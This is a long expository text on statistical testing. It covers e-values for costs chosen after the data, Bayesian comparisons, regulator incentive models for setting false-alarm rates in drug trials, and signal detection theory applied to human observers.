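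The safety margin also affects the tradeoff between false alarms and detections. With 200 cases set aside, the umbrella algorithm lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2.5%, where loosening the threshold slightly would add only about 21 false alarms per extra detection. A screener willing to accept 30 would find this classifier too strict, but would find one with a true false-alarm rate of 5% too lax. Collecting more cases to narrow the margin would not fix this unless the screener also lowered the limit.

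Setting a limit on the false-alarm rate doesn't require knowing the base rate, but working out how many false alarms each extra detection brings does. With the same classifier and a 5% limit, one more detection brings about 520 more false alarms if one person in 1,000 has the disease, and about 5 if one in ten does. A health service that uses the same limit in both populations therefore accepts about 100 times as many false alarms per extra detection in the population where the disease is rarer.

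## Keeping an error guarantee when the costs are set after the data

People often decide what to do with a result only after seeing it, and that decision affects what a mistake would cost. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) gives the example of a vaccine trial during a pandemic. The null hypothesis is that the vaccine's efficacy is at most 30%, and the alternative is that it is at least 50%. Officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the trial rejects the null. But the p-value is far below α, and the virus may be spreading faster than expected, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40 instead. That would do more good if the vaccine works and waste more if it doesn't.

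The original α limited false alarms under the original plan. If the p-value turns out to be 0.001, the officials can't treat it as if they had chosen α = 0.001 from the start and use that to justify a more drastic action. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) points out that an epidemiologist who rejects at whatever level the p-value happens to reach, up to 0.10, has a false-alarm rate of 10%, even in a study that reports a level of 0.01.

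### A limit on expected loss

Grünwald restates the Neyman–Pearson guarantee as a limit on expected loss, so that it covers actions with different costs. Suppose that, if the null is true, acting causes a loss L and doing nothing causes none. A test with false-alarm rate α then has an expected loss of αL under the null. The analyst chooses a maximum, ℓ, for this expected loss and looks for the test with the fewest misses that meets this limit. The limit on α is therefore ℓ/L, which is 0.05 if L is 20ℓ and 0.01 if L is 100ℓ. With one possible action and a fixed L, this is the ordinary theory with the limit stated as a loss instead of a probability.

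Suppose the officials can choose among three vaccination programmes or do nothing. The obvious extension is to take the strongest action for which the p-value times the loss is at most ℓ. If the data are continuous, the p-value under the null is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives the following losses.

| Action | Loss if the null is true | p-value required | Chance of this action under the null | Contribution to expected loss |
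|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate over-60s | 20ℓ | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.8ℓ |
| Vaccinate over-40s | 100ℓ | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.8ℓ |
| Vaccinate everyone | 500ℓ | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.0ℓ |

The total is 2.6ℓ, more than twice the limit. Each action would bring the expected loss up to the limit if it were the only one available, so a rule that allows all three exceeds it. The expected loss rises further with a longer list of actions. It is 5.5ℓ for ten actions whose losses double from 2ℓ to 1,024ℓ, and Grünwald shows that it can grow without bound.

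The limit can also fail when officials only ever consider one programme, if the data influence which one. In Grünwald's second example, advisers propose the 20ℓ programme if the p-value is above 0.02, the 100ℓ programme if it is between 0.001 and 0.02, and the 500ℓ programme if it is lower still. Officials who accept every proposal with a p-value of 0.05 or less have an expected loss under the null of

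0.03 × 20ℓ + 0.019 × 100ℓ + 0.001 × 500ℓ = 3ℓ.

Grünwald attributes this figure to the p-value rule above, but that rule would reject the 100ℓ programme for p-values between 0.01 and 0.02. Applied strictly, the rule gives 2ℓ, which still exceeds the limit.

For two simple hypotheses, the p-value rule is the same as running the lemma's most powerful test at every α at once. Each test is the best for its own cost, but the expected loss can exceed ℓ when someone chooses the cost after seeing the data.

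### The e-value rule

Grünwald's solution replaces the p-value with an e-value, a nonnegative statistic that averages at most 1 under every version of the null. Large e-values are evidence against the null, and the analyst has to choose the statistic before seeing the data.

The likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses is an e-value because its average under the null, the sum of p₀ × (p₁/p₀) over all results, equals the sum of p₁, which is 1. In Tabri's example with three results, the ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5 and their probabilities under the null are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the average is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.

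Grünwald's rule is to take the strongest action whose loss under the null is at most the e-value times ℓ. In the vaccine example, officials need an e-value of 20 to vaccinate the over-60s, 100 to vaccinate the over-40s and 500 to vaccinate everyone. The proof that this keeps the limit takes two lines:

1. Whatever the result, and however anyone chose the available actions, the loss under the null is at most e × ℓ.
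2. The average loss under the null is therefore at most ℓ times the average of e, which is at most ℓ.

The proof does not require knowing what officials would have proposed after a different result, which is usually impossible to reconstruct. It also covers decisions made years later. Grünwald imagines a company that finds two 15-year-old studies of a medicine, both of which rejected the null at α = 0.05. The medicine was too expensive to produce then, but a new process has made it cheap, and the company would go ahead if α had been below 0.01. It can safely act on an e-value above 100 but not on a p-value below 0.01.

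An ordinary test can also be written as an e-value. A test at α = 0.05 corresponds to a statistic that is 20 if the test rejects the null and 0 if it doesn't, so its average under the null is 0.05 × 20 = 1. But this statistic is never higher than 20, so even overwhelming data cannot justify the 100ℓ programme.

### The price in missed signals

In the restless-legs trial with 64 patients per arm, suppose approving a useless drug causes a loss of 20ℓ. The ordinary test can use α = 0.05, which requires an observed difference of 2.33 points and misses 12% of drugs with a 4-point benefit. Requiring a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the cutoff to 3.50 points. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, far below the 5% that the limit allows, and the miss rate triples to 36%.

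Grünwald calculates that even a likelihood ratio designed to reach 20 as early as possible needs about 1.75 times as many observations as the ordinary one-sided test to have 80% power at α = 0.05. For a 4-point benefit, that means 87 patients per arm instead of 50. Many e-values allow analysts to stop the trial as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which can considerably reduce the number of patients needed. Analysts can also multiply e-values from successive studies, even if the first result was the reason for running the second. For example, e-values of 5 and 6 from two studies of the same drug multiply to 30, which is enough for the 20ℓ action.

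Analysts can turn a p-value into an e-value with a standard formula, but this usually loses more power. One such formula, 1/√p − 1, reaches 20 only when p is below about 0.0023. In the 64-patient trial, an analyst who used it would miss half of the drugs with a 4-point benefit.

### Which e-value to use

Any rule that keeps the expected loss under the null within ℓ, however anyone chooses the costs, can be written in terms of an e-value. For each result, the e-value is the largest loss the rule could cause under the null, divided by ℓ. This ratio is an e-value because it averages at most 1 under the null, and the rule's loss under the null never exceeds ℓ times the ratio.

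A rule is admissible if it keeps the limit and no other rule that does so always acts at least as strongly and sometimes more strongly. Grünwald's main theorem is that every admissible rule takes the strongest action that some e-value permits. Conversely, a rule that takes the strongest action an e-value permits is admissible if the e-value averages exactly 1 under some version of the null, the same results are impossible under every version of the null, and the possible losses include every value the e-value can take.

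This theorem allows a very wide range of rules. For example, the likelihood ratio for a drug that makes patients 4 points worse also averages 1 under the null. A rule based on it would approve drugs when patients did badly. The rule is still admissible in Grünwald's sense, because no other e-value is at least as large for every result and larger for some.

Chugg and colleagues use a stricter standard for decisions between two options, such as approving or rejecting a drug. They compare rules by their average loss from misses under the alternative. If that comparison allows the costs to depend on the data in any way at all, almost as many rules survive as before. If it instead takes each possible cost in turn, as though it had been fixed in advance, many fewer do. For two simple hypotheses with continuous data and no randomising, the admissible rules are then exactly those with an e-value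 that

- averages 1 under the null,
- never falls as the likelihood ratio rises, and
- takes only values that match a possible loss (in units of ℓ), or zero.

If only one loss is possible, the lemma's most powerful test is the only such rule. The limit on losses under the null still holds when someone chooses the costs after seeing the data. Only the comparison of misses assumes fixed costs.

The last condition matters in the restless-legs trial. Suppose everyone knows in advance that approving a useless drug will cost 20ℓ, 100ℓ or 500ℓ, but not which. A likelihood ratio of 60 allows approval only at the lowest cost, as a ratio of 20 does, so part of the allowance is unused. Under the null, the likelihood-ratio rule has an expected loss of at most 0.29ℓ with these three costs. An analyst can use the rest of the allowance by setting the e-value to 20 when x is between 1.91 and 2.75, 100 between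 2.75 and 3.29, 500 above that and 0 below 1.91. Its average under the null is 20 × 0.025 + 100 × 0.0025 + 500 × 0.0005 = 1. The table gives each rule's false-alarm rate, then its miss rate.

| Loss from a false alarm | Likelihood ratio | E-value of 0, 20, 100 or 500 | E-value of 0 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20ℓ | 0.7%, 36% | 2.8%, 18% | 5%, 12% |
| 100ℓ | 0.12%, 58% | 0.3%, 47% | 0%, 100% |
| 500ℓ | 0.015%, 78% | 0.05%, 68% | 0%, 100% |

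The middle rule misses fewer effective drugs than the likelihood ratio at all three costs. The right-hand rule is the ordinary 5% test, which is best if the cost turns out to be 20ℓ but useless if it is higher. Choosing between these two rules requires judging in advance which costs are likely. If the cost could take any value, the likelihood ratio becomes admissible, because any rule that misses fewer effective drugs than it does at one cost must miss more at another.

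Chugg and colleagues leave several questions open, including full versions of their theorems for composite hypotheses and for more than two actions.

### What kind of guarantee it is

The guarantee applies to the average loss over many studies of true nulls, including those in which nobody acted, so an e-value of 20 does not mean that only 5% of such results are false alarms. If one drug in 100 works, about half of the drugs with a likelihood ratio of 20 or more in the 64-patient trial are useless.

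Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, asks whether this is the right way to extend the false-alarm rate to levels chosen after the data. The e-value guarantee divides the actual false-alarm rate at each reported level by that level, and requires the average ratio to be at most 1. This is weaker than the natural requirement that, among studies that end up using a level of 1%, at most 1% of true nulls are rejected, and likewise for every other level. Koning notes that the stronger requirement generally cannot be met.

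Koning proves that this is the only criterion that meets three conditions. Whether a procedure is valid must depend only on how often the analyst reports each decision. The criterion must agree with the ordinary definition of validity when the level is fixed. And picking a procedure at random must be valid if all the candidates are valid and invalid if all are invalid.

P-values fail the last condition. In Koning's example, one p-value falls at or below 0.01 with probability 2% under the null, and another falls at or below 0.05 with probability 8%, so both are invalid. But their distributions are such that tossing a fair coin to choose which one to report gives a valid p-value. This cannot happen with e-values, because two invalid e-values each have an expected value above 1 under the null, and the average of two numbers above 1 is also above 1. Someone who considers the coin toss a legitimate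 part of the procedure can reject Koning's condition and keep p-values, but must then accept that a valid report can come from a procedure known to be invalid.

Some researchers use a different criterion, requiring only that the overall false-alarm rate be no higher than the average reported level. This criterion is easy to abuse. Suppose an analyst rejects 5% of true nulls, reporting a level of 0.001 for those rejections and 0.10 otherwise. The average reported level is about 0.095, so the analyst meets the criterion, even though false rejections at a reported level of 0.001 occur 50 times as often as they should.

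### What the limit leaves open

Someone still has to choose ℓ, and the trial's result must not influence that choice. Grünwald suggests setting ℓ to the cost of a miss, which is the loss from doing nothing when action was needed. Officials could raise ℓ because the virus is spreading faster, as long as the reason does not depend on the trial's own data.

The limit also doesn't restrict how many signals the rule misses, so doing nothing in every case would satisfy it. Grünwald's theory requires stronger actions to be better when the signal is present, but it doesn't specify how much better. The rule therefore always takes the strongest permitted action. If vaccinating people in their forties and fifties would prevent very few cases, officials might sensibly stop at the over-60s even with an e-value of 100, but the rule doesn't take the size of that benefit into account.

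In practice, good e-values are not available for every problem. Grünwald lists common tests that have them, such as the t-test, the comparison of two proportions and the logrank test for survival times. In 2024 they were still lacking for many regression models in which analysts do not know how the variable of interest depends on the others. A general-purpose method exists for such cases, but it has low power when a regression has many variables.

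Approximate e-values for large samples have since filled part of this gap. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, study one for the mean of almost any distribution with finite variance. If T is the sum of the deviations from the hypothesised mean, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, the e-value is

exp(λT − λ²/2).

The analyst has to fix λ before seeing the data, but the best λ depends on the level the analyst will eventually use. For levels between 0.001 and 0.2, a wrong guess makes the confidence interval at most about 18% wider than it would be with the ideal λ. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values*, a June 2026 paper, develops another large-sample family for the same purpose.

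### Compared with a Bayesian

A Bayesian can apply any costs set after the data to the posterior probability of a signal. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the lowest posterior expected loss remains optimal on average over the prior, however the costs depend on the data. This approach also accounts directly for the cost of a miss, but unlike the e-value rule, it requires a base rate.

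For two simple hypotheses, the approaches are closer than they look. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, which may depend on the data, and M the cost of a miss, which does not. A Bayesian with base rate π acts when

C ≤ likelihood ratio × Mπ/(1 − π).

This is the e-value rule with ℓ = Mπ/(1 − π), so the Bayesian's expected loss under the null stays within ℓ even if the base rate is wrong. Choosing ℓ is in effect choosing a base rate, and Grünwald's suggestion of setting ℓ to the cost of a miss corresponds to a base rate of one half.

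Suppose the restless-legs trial shows a difference of 4 points, which gives a likelihood ratio of 55, and a false alarm turns out to cost 20 times as much as a miss. With ℓ equal to M, the e-value rule approves the drug. A Bayesian who thinks half of such drugs work also approves it, with a posterior probability of 98% that it works. A Bayesian who thinks one in 100 works gets a posterior probability of 36% and rejects it. If one in 100 is the right base rate, an analyst who keeps ℓ equal to M approves too many useless drugs, despite staying within the limit.

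The two approaches differ when the null is composite. A Bayesian then averages over the versions of the null, and a low average loss can hide a high loss under one of them. Priors meant to represent ignorance carry a similar risk. Grünwald considers a normal measurement with an unknown mean and a flat prior, which makes Bayesian intervals identical to ordinary confidence intervals. The cost of missing the true mean grows with the measurement at a rate that makes the interval for any clearly positive measurement stop just short of zero. If the true mean is zero, all of these intervals miss it. The analyst calculates an expected loss of 1 each time, but the true expected loss is then infinite. The analyst would not notice this from the costs, since the largest in a simulated run of 20 was only 10.4. An interval built from e-values would have kept the expected loss within the limit, even if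 nobody knew how the costs depended on the data.

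## Deciding whether to fix the false-alarm rate or weigh the errors

An analyst who could estimate the costs and the base rate might still prefer to fix α and then minimise misses. Four arguments favour this, even though using the same α for every sample size implies inconsistent error costs, as shown earlier. The arguments concern prior probabilities, the many users of a scientific result, applicants who profit from false alarms, and the ease of checking a rule announced in advance.

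### Error rates that hold under any prior

In *On the use and interpretation of certain test criteria* (1928), Neyman and Pearson objected that Bayes' theorem requires prior probabilities, which follow from the problem only in exceptional cases. Otherwise the statistician has to assume them, for instance by treating all hypotheses as equally probable, and Neyman and Pearson considered any such assumption arbitrary. In their second paper of 1933, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, they looked for useful statements that hold whatever the prior probabilities are.

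Limiting α also limits the overall probability that a trial ends in a false alarm, even when π, the proportion of drugs that work, is unknown. That probability is (1 − π)α, which never exceeds α. If α is 2.5%, no more than about 25 trials in 1,000 will lead to approval of a useless drug, whether half of all drugs work or none do.

The total probability of error has no comparably low limit. If the alternative includes effects close to zero, the miss rate for those effects is close to 1 − α, so either α or the worst miss rate is about one half or more. Neyman and Pearson remarked in a footnote that the limit might be much lower if the analyst left out alternatives that differ only slightly from the null. Their reason, that missing such alternatives is not serious enough to count as an error, is already a judgement about costs.

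The guarantee also doesn't show that α is well chosen. At the restless-legs trial's α of 2.5%, about 3% of approved drugs are useless if half of the drugs tested work, and about 75% if one in 100 works. The false-alarm rate stays within 2.5% in both cases, but few regulators would find both acceptable. Distrust of priors is not a reason to choose 2.5%, because an analyst who refuses to assume a base rate can use the minimax rule, which gave an α of 21% when a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

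Neyman's later account of testing weakens the argument further. He described tests as "inductive behaviour", in which accepting a hypothesis means adopting a course of action rather than a belief. His *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) treats Wald's "statistical decisions" as a substitute for that phrase and traces the idea of a cost function for wrong judgements to Laplace and Gauss. If tests are rules for acting, the consequences of the actions matter when choosing a rule. The argument from priors is most persuasive when nobody can estimate the base rate or when it keeps changing, but even then someone has to choose α.

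### One result and many users

Ronald Fisher, who developed many of the significance tests that scientists use, thought that costs had no place in science. The blog post *R.A. Fisher* (2018) reprints the summary of his 1955 attack on the view that these tests are acceptance procedures leading to decisions. Manufacturers who inspect a batch of goods know what they will do with it and what a mistake would cost, but scientists cannot foresee the consequences of a result, because people with many different aims will use it. Fisher also objected to the concept of a miss, since the null hypothesis alone does not determine how often misses occur.

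Neyman replied that a testing problem makes sense only if it specifies the alternatives, and that Fisher's own school acted on the results of tests. Fisher and Frank Yates had recommended field experiments with three or fewer replicates. If a test found no significant interaction between two treatments, they analysed the results as if there were none. Neyman had shown in 1935 that, with three replicates, misses could make seriously misleading results far more common than the significance level suggested. His reply is a good answer to the claim that scientists can ignore misses, but it doesn't help a scientist who doesn't know who will use a result.

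The statistician John Tukey developed that side of the objection in a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960. According to Daniël Lakens's summary, *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (2022), Tukey worried that decision theory would take over all of statistics, and wanted a "conclusion theory" to complement it. For Tukey, a decision is a choice to act for the present as if something were true, given the stakes in a particular situation. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept, without considering the consequences of any particular action, until unusually strong evidence counts against it. A low, fixed α seems to suit conclusions, because other scientists will build on them and researchers can usually wait for more data.

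Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, finds Tukey's categories of conclusion and decision clear as descriptions but not distinct enough to tell a researcher which method to use. The philosopher Richard Rudner had raised a deeper objection in 1953. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would require more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. It applies to Tukey's conclusions too, because a stricter standard reduces false conclusions but delays true ones.

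Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let each user apply their own error costs. The same batch of vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and no single verdict on its safety suits both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief in a hypothesis is different from accepting a second hypothesis about that degree. In 2000 Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists also make judgements before they reach any probability. In a study of dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and how the borderline slides are classified affects both error rates.

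The restless-legs trial shows how much information can be lost when a report gives only the verdict. Suppose the observed difference is 2.5 points, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but the investigators report only that the result is not significant at the 2.5% level. That report is about five times as probable if the drug does nothing as if it has a 4-point benefit, so the report's likelihood ratio is 0.2. Someone with a threshold of 1 would reject the drug after reading the report, although they would have approved it if they had seen the data. If half of such drugs work, this person makes the wrong choice in 10.9% of trials when relying on verdicts and in 7.9% when given the likelihood ratios. Someone with a threshold of 1/10 would approve the drug whether or not the result was significant, so the verdict is useless to them.

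Publishing the likelihood ratio serves both users and, unlike Jeffrey's proposal, doesn't require the scientist to choose a prior. If the alternative is composite, the scientist can publish the likelihood for each possible effect and let users weight the effects themselves. The variety of users is therefore a better reason to report more of the evidence than to fix α.

Scientists may still want a common standard for what to call a finding. *A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher's Approach* shows that this standard can also come from decision theory. In its version of a test, the researcher either reports a finding or gives no firm conclusion, instead of choosing between two hypotheses. The relevant losses are then those from making a false claim and from saying nothing.

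### Applicants who know their product does not work

A lenient threshold gives companies more reason to test drugs that probably don't work, which lowers the base rate of effective drugs among those tested. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) models this as a game between a regulator and a company.

1. The regulator announces a test and its false-alarm rate α.
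2. The company, which knows whether its product works, decides whether to pay c for a trial.
3. If the product passes, the regulator approves it and the company earns b.

A useless product passes with probability at most α, so its trial brings an expected profit of at most αb − c. If α is no larger than c/b, the company can't expect to profit from testing a useless product.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $400 million, so that c/b is 0.025. At an α of 2.5%, a company with a useless drug expects to earn 0.025 × $400 million, or $10 million, which only covers the cost of the trial. At an α of 5%, it would expect a profit of $10 million. A company whose drug has a 4-point benefit still applies at an α of 2.5%, because it expects a profit of about $313 million, given the restless-legs trial's 81% power.

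If companies that can only break even stay away, the regulator never tests, and so never approves, a useless drug. Lowering α below c/b then adds misses without preventing any false alarms. This gives a reason to limit α first and then minimise misses, even if false alarms are not many times worse than misses.

A regulator who ignored how companies respond to α could approve more useless drugs than working ones. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every one that works. When α is 2.5%, only working drugs enter trials, and 19% of them fail the test. The regulator might relax α to 7.9% to raise power to 92%. Companies could then expect a profit of about $21 million from each trial of a useless drug. If all the useless drugs entered trials, the regulator would approve 157 of them for every 92 working drugs it approved.

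The case for deterrence depends on a large supply of useless products. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidate drugs for every one they submit to a late-stage trial. In an earlier paper, *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan and colleagues worry that Isakov and colleagues derived lenient thresholds from the burden of disease without accounting for the useless drugs that companies would then choose to test. At the 27.9% false-alarm rate calculated for pancreatic cancer, a $50 million trial of a useless drug would be profitable on average if approval was worth more than about $179 million.

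Companies are rarely certain that a drug is useless, and a limit of c/b may not deter a company that thinks its drug has even a small chance of working. In the $400 million example, a company that gives its drug a 1% chance of working has a 3.3% chance of approval, so its expected profit is about $3 million. Three-quarters of the approvals from such trials would be for useless drugs.

Bates and colleagues derive a stricter limit in the 2023 paper. A company enters only if its overall chance of approval is at least c/b. The chance that its drug is useless and passes anyway is at most α, so the probability that an approved drug is useless is at most αb/c. They suggest setting α at about a quarter of c/b, which keeps that probability below 25%. In the example, α would be 0.625%. A company would then enter only if it believed its drug had at least a 3% chance of working, but the trial would miss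 37% of drugs with a 4-point benefit, instead of 19%.

Tetenov shows that, under some conditions, the more lenient limit of c/b still protects the regulator when companies are uncertain. The results differ because in Tetenov's model the regulator loses nothing by approving a product with exactly zero effect. The stricter limit is more suitable if useless drugs waste money or displace better treatment.

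### When profits differ between products

The same α can deter one company and attract another. Bates and colleagues (2022) compare three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, with a total trial cost of $50 million. The table shows a company's expected profit from testing a placebo.

| Approval rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
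|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant at 2.5% | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial, significant at 0.5% | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, either significant at 2.5% | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

Deterrence requires an α of at most 5% for the $1 billion drug and 0.05% for the $100 billion one. The rule in the top row is 80 times stricter than necessary for the first drug and slightly too lenient for the second. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) calculates a limit of 14.9% for a representative drug, using published averages of $119 million for trial cost and $802 million for profit. Drugs in the top tenth earn about 5.5 times as much, so their limit is 2.7%.

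A regulator could set α separately for each product, but would need to know its likely profit. It could instead change the costs and profits, and Tetenov interprets the US Orphan Drug Act, which supports drugs for rare conditions, as an attempt to do this. Bates and colleagues note that useless products are also discouraged by lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay for drugs with weak evidence. These checks may allow a higher α than the calculation suggests.

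Regulators could also cap a company's earnings at the cost of its trial multiplied by an e-value. An e-value averages at most 1 under the null, so a company with a useless product cannot expect to profit, however large the market. Bates and colleagues (2022) prove that a company that knows its product works, and can choose any e-value, will choose an all-or-nothing licence based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma's most powerful test, with α equal to c/b.

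*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to companies that can stop a trial whenever they like. If entry costs $10 million, a regulator could allow sales worth $100 million once the likelihood ratio reaches 20, and a further $500 million once it reaches 100. A useless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the first level and a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the second. Each permission is therefore worth at most $5 million on average to the maker of a useless product, so the two together are worth no more than the entry cost.

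Companies also differ in how confident they are in their drugs. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that a regulator can offer several tests at different prices, so that companies reveal their confidence by choosing one. Suppose approval is worth $400 million, and the restless-legs trial costs $10 million with an α of 0.5% or $90 million with an α of 7.9%. A company that gives its drug an 80% chance of working expects to make $211 million from the lenient test and $182 million from the strict one. A company that gives its drug a 20% chance expects $9 million from the lenient test and $40 million from the strict one. Each therefore chooses the test that suits its drug's chance of working. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose money on either test.

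The best α also depends on the number of hypotheses, because a company that can test a drug in many subgroups for the price of one has more chances to profit from a false alarm. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026) analyse this incentive in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. In their model, the best α for each test is the research cost divided by the product of the number of tests and the benefit from each rejection. Doubling the number of tests therefore halves α if the cost is fixed, but leaves α unchanged if the cost doubles too. Using drug-trial cost data, they calculate that an α of 5% for one test should become 3.2% for each of two tests and 2.6% for each of three.

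Under this model, α should also be higher in larger trials, because they cost more. Keeping the likelihood-ratio threshold k constant instead makes α fall as trials get larger. If doubling the restless-legs trial to 128 patients per arm doubled its cost to $20 million, the deterrence limit would rise from 2.5% to 5%, while α at a k of 4.7 would fall from 2.5% to 0.85%. The deterrence calculation assumes that the limit keeps useless drugs out, so the regulator can concentrate on reducing misses, whereas the constant-k calculation assumes that the same share of useless drugs enters trials whatever the threshold.

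A regulator can account for how companies respond to its choice of α and still weigh both errors. Chen, Hossain and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, do this for companies that know how effective their product is and choose the size of their trial. They find a critical α at which a company whose product is only as good as existing ones would just break even. Raising α up to that point reduces misses without causing false alarms, so the best α is never below it. The best α may be higher, but the regulator then has to weigh more false alarms against fewer misses.

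Chen and colleagues count a good product that never enters a trial as a miss, which matters for drugs with low revenue. They also show why a regulator should not judge α by the failures it sees in trials. Raising α can attract products that are only slightly better than existing ones and often fail, so the miss rate among products in trials can rise even as the share of all good products that go unapproved falls.

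### Announcing the rule in advance

Deterrence works only if companies believe that the regulator will apply the announced rule. A fixed α is easy to announce, and an auditor can check it without knowing the costs, the base rate or the size of real effects. For example, if α is 2.5%, an auditor who applies the test to 1,000 data sets simulated with no effect should expect about 25 false alarms.

Error weights are easier to adjust to get a preferred decision than a fixed false-alarm rate is. Suppose half of restless-legs drugs work, and a trial observes a difference of 2.2 points. If the effect worth detecting is 4 points, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the drug is approved if that ratio exceeds the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss. An official who wants to approve the drug can call the two errors equally bad, and one who wants to reject it can call a false alarm three times as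 bad. The first official could even accept the second's weighting but argue that the effect worth detecting is 2 points, which raises the likelihood ratio to 3.3, enough for approval. With α fixed at 2.5%, the cutoff is 2.77 points, so the drug is rejected whichever of these arguments is made.

A fixed α still does not prevent every manipulation. A company that runs three independent trials of a useless drug and reports only the best has a 7.3% chance of passing a test with α = 2.5%. In Tetenov's model this would not be profitable, because the company pays for every trial, but searching through many outcomes of a single trial may cost almost nothing. Viviano and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that researchers register their experiments in advance. Regulators can also depart from their usual standards. Bates and colleagues note that the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab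 after one trial with a significant result and one without.

Regulators can register weights too. If they publish the cost ratio, base rate and effect size before the trial, these determine a cutoff, and an auditor can check its false-alarm rate in the same way. Committing before the data arrive protects against adjustment under either approach. With a conventional false-alarm rate, though, nobody has to negotiate weights for each new product, so interested parties have fewer opportunities to influence them. A regulator could keep part of that advantage by setting weights for whole classes of products.

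### A procedure for choosing

Someone deciding between a fixed rate and a weighted rule can work through five steps.

1. **Check who gains from a false alarm.** If the party supplying the evidence does, divide the cost of a trial by the profit from a false approval and treat the result as a provisional upper limit on α. Use a lower limit if applicants are uncertain about their products and approving a useless one is costly. Exceed the limit only if the additional good products are worth the useless ones that will enter.
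2. **Check who will use the result.** One decision-maker with known stakes should weigh the errors. For many users with different stakes, publish the likelihood ratio or the data, and use a fixed rate only to decide what to call a finding.
3. **Check the base rate and the costs.** Reliable estimates favour weighing, including estimates that are only roughly right when the data are strong. If the base rate is unknown but the costs are not, use the minimax rule. If nobody can agree on the costs, limit the more serious error and check what exchange rate the limit implies.
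4. **Check whether the amount of data varies.** If the costs and base rate stay the same across small and large studies, keep k constant instead of α. If larger studies cost applicants more, recalculate the limit from the first step for each size.
5. **Commit before seeing the data.** Publish the cutoff, its α and the k it implies. If the costs may change after the result, use an e-value.

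## Checking whether a person's threshold fits the payoffs

People who make yes-or-no judgements for a living, such as radiologists and baggage screeners, rarely choose a threshold explicitly. But their hit and false-alarm rates show which threshold they are using, and anyone who knows the error costs and base rate can check whether it fits. Psychologists have run this check since the 1950s in experiments where they set the payoffs themselves.

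### From radar to perception

The likelihood-ratio test reached psychology through engineering. Michael Landy, a vision scientist, traces signal detection theory to two 1954 papers on signals in noisy channels, one by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox and the other by Van Meter and Middleton (Landy, *Signal Detection Theory*). Also in 1954, Tanner and Swets applied the approach to people looking for a light against a uniformly lit background (*A decision-making theory of visual detection*). Green and Swets summarised the early work in a 1966 textbook.

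Wixted credits the idea that perception is noisy to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels heavier on some occasions than on others because of random variation in the nervous system. Signal detection theory, which came much later, added a decision in which the observer compares a noisy impression with a cutoff. A false alarm therefore happens because noise felt like a signal, not because the observer guessed.

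A rival account holds that people either detect a signal or don't, and sometimes guess "yes" when they don't. The two accounts predict different hit rates when an observer becomes more cautious. Suppose someone has 90% hits and 20% false alarms, then cuts false alarms to 5%. If false alarms are guesses, the observer truly detects 87.5% of signals and still has about 88% hits after guessing less often. If the observer has moved a cutoff along two normal curves, hits fall to 68%. Swets, Green and colleagues reported in *Signal Detection by Human Observers* that statistical decision theory accurately describes how people detect simple sights and sounds.

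### Measuring the separation and the threshold

We can measure d and k for the same observer, who has 90% hits and 20% false alarms, if we assume two normal curves of equal width.

1. Convert each rate to a position on the standard normal curve, using the inverse of Φ. The hit rate gives 1.28 and the false-alarm rate gives −0.84.
2. Subtract the second from the first. The separation d is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12.
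3. Calculate the threshold, k = exp[(0.84² − 1.28²)/2] = 0.63.
4. Compare it with the value that the costs and base rate require, ω(1 − π)/π.

A k of 0.63 suits an observer for whom a miss is 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm if half of the trials contain a signal, or 14 times as bad if one in ten does. We can't tell from the hits and false alarms alone which of these describes the observer.

In an experiment, the psychologist knows both the base rate and the payoffs. Suppose half of the trials contain a signal, and the observer earns 3 points for a hit, 1 point for a correct rejection and nothing for an error. The formula for four payoffs then gives k = 1/3, which puts the best cutoff at 0.54. An observer who ignored the payoffs would put the cutoff midway between the curves, at 1.06. This observer's cutoff is 0.84, about 43% of the way from 1.06 to 0.54.

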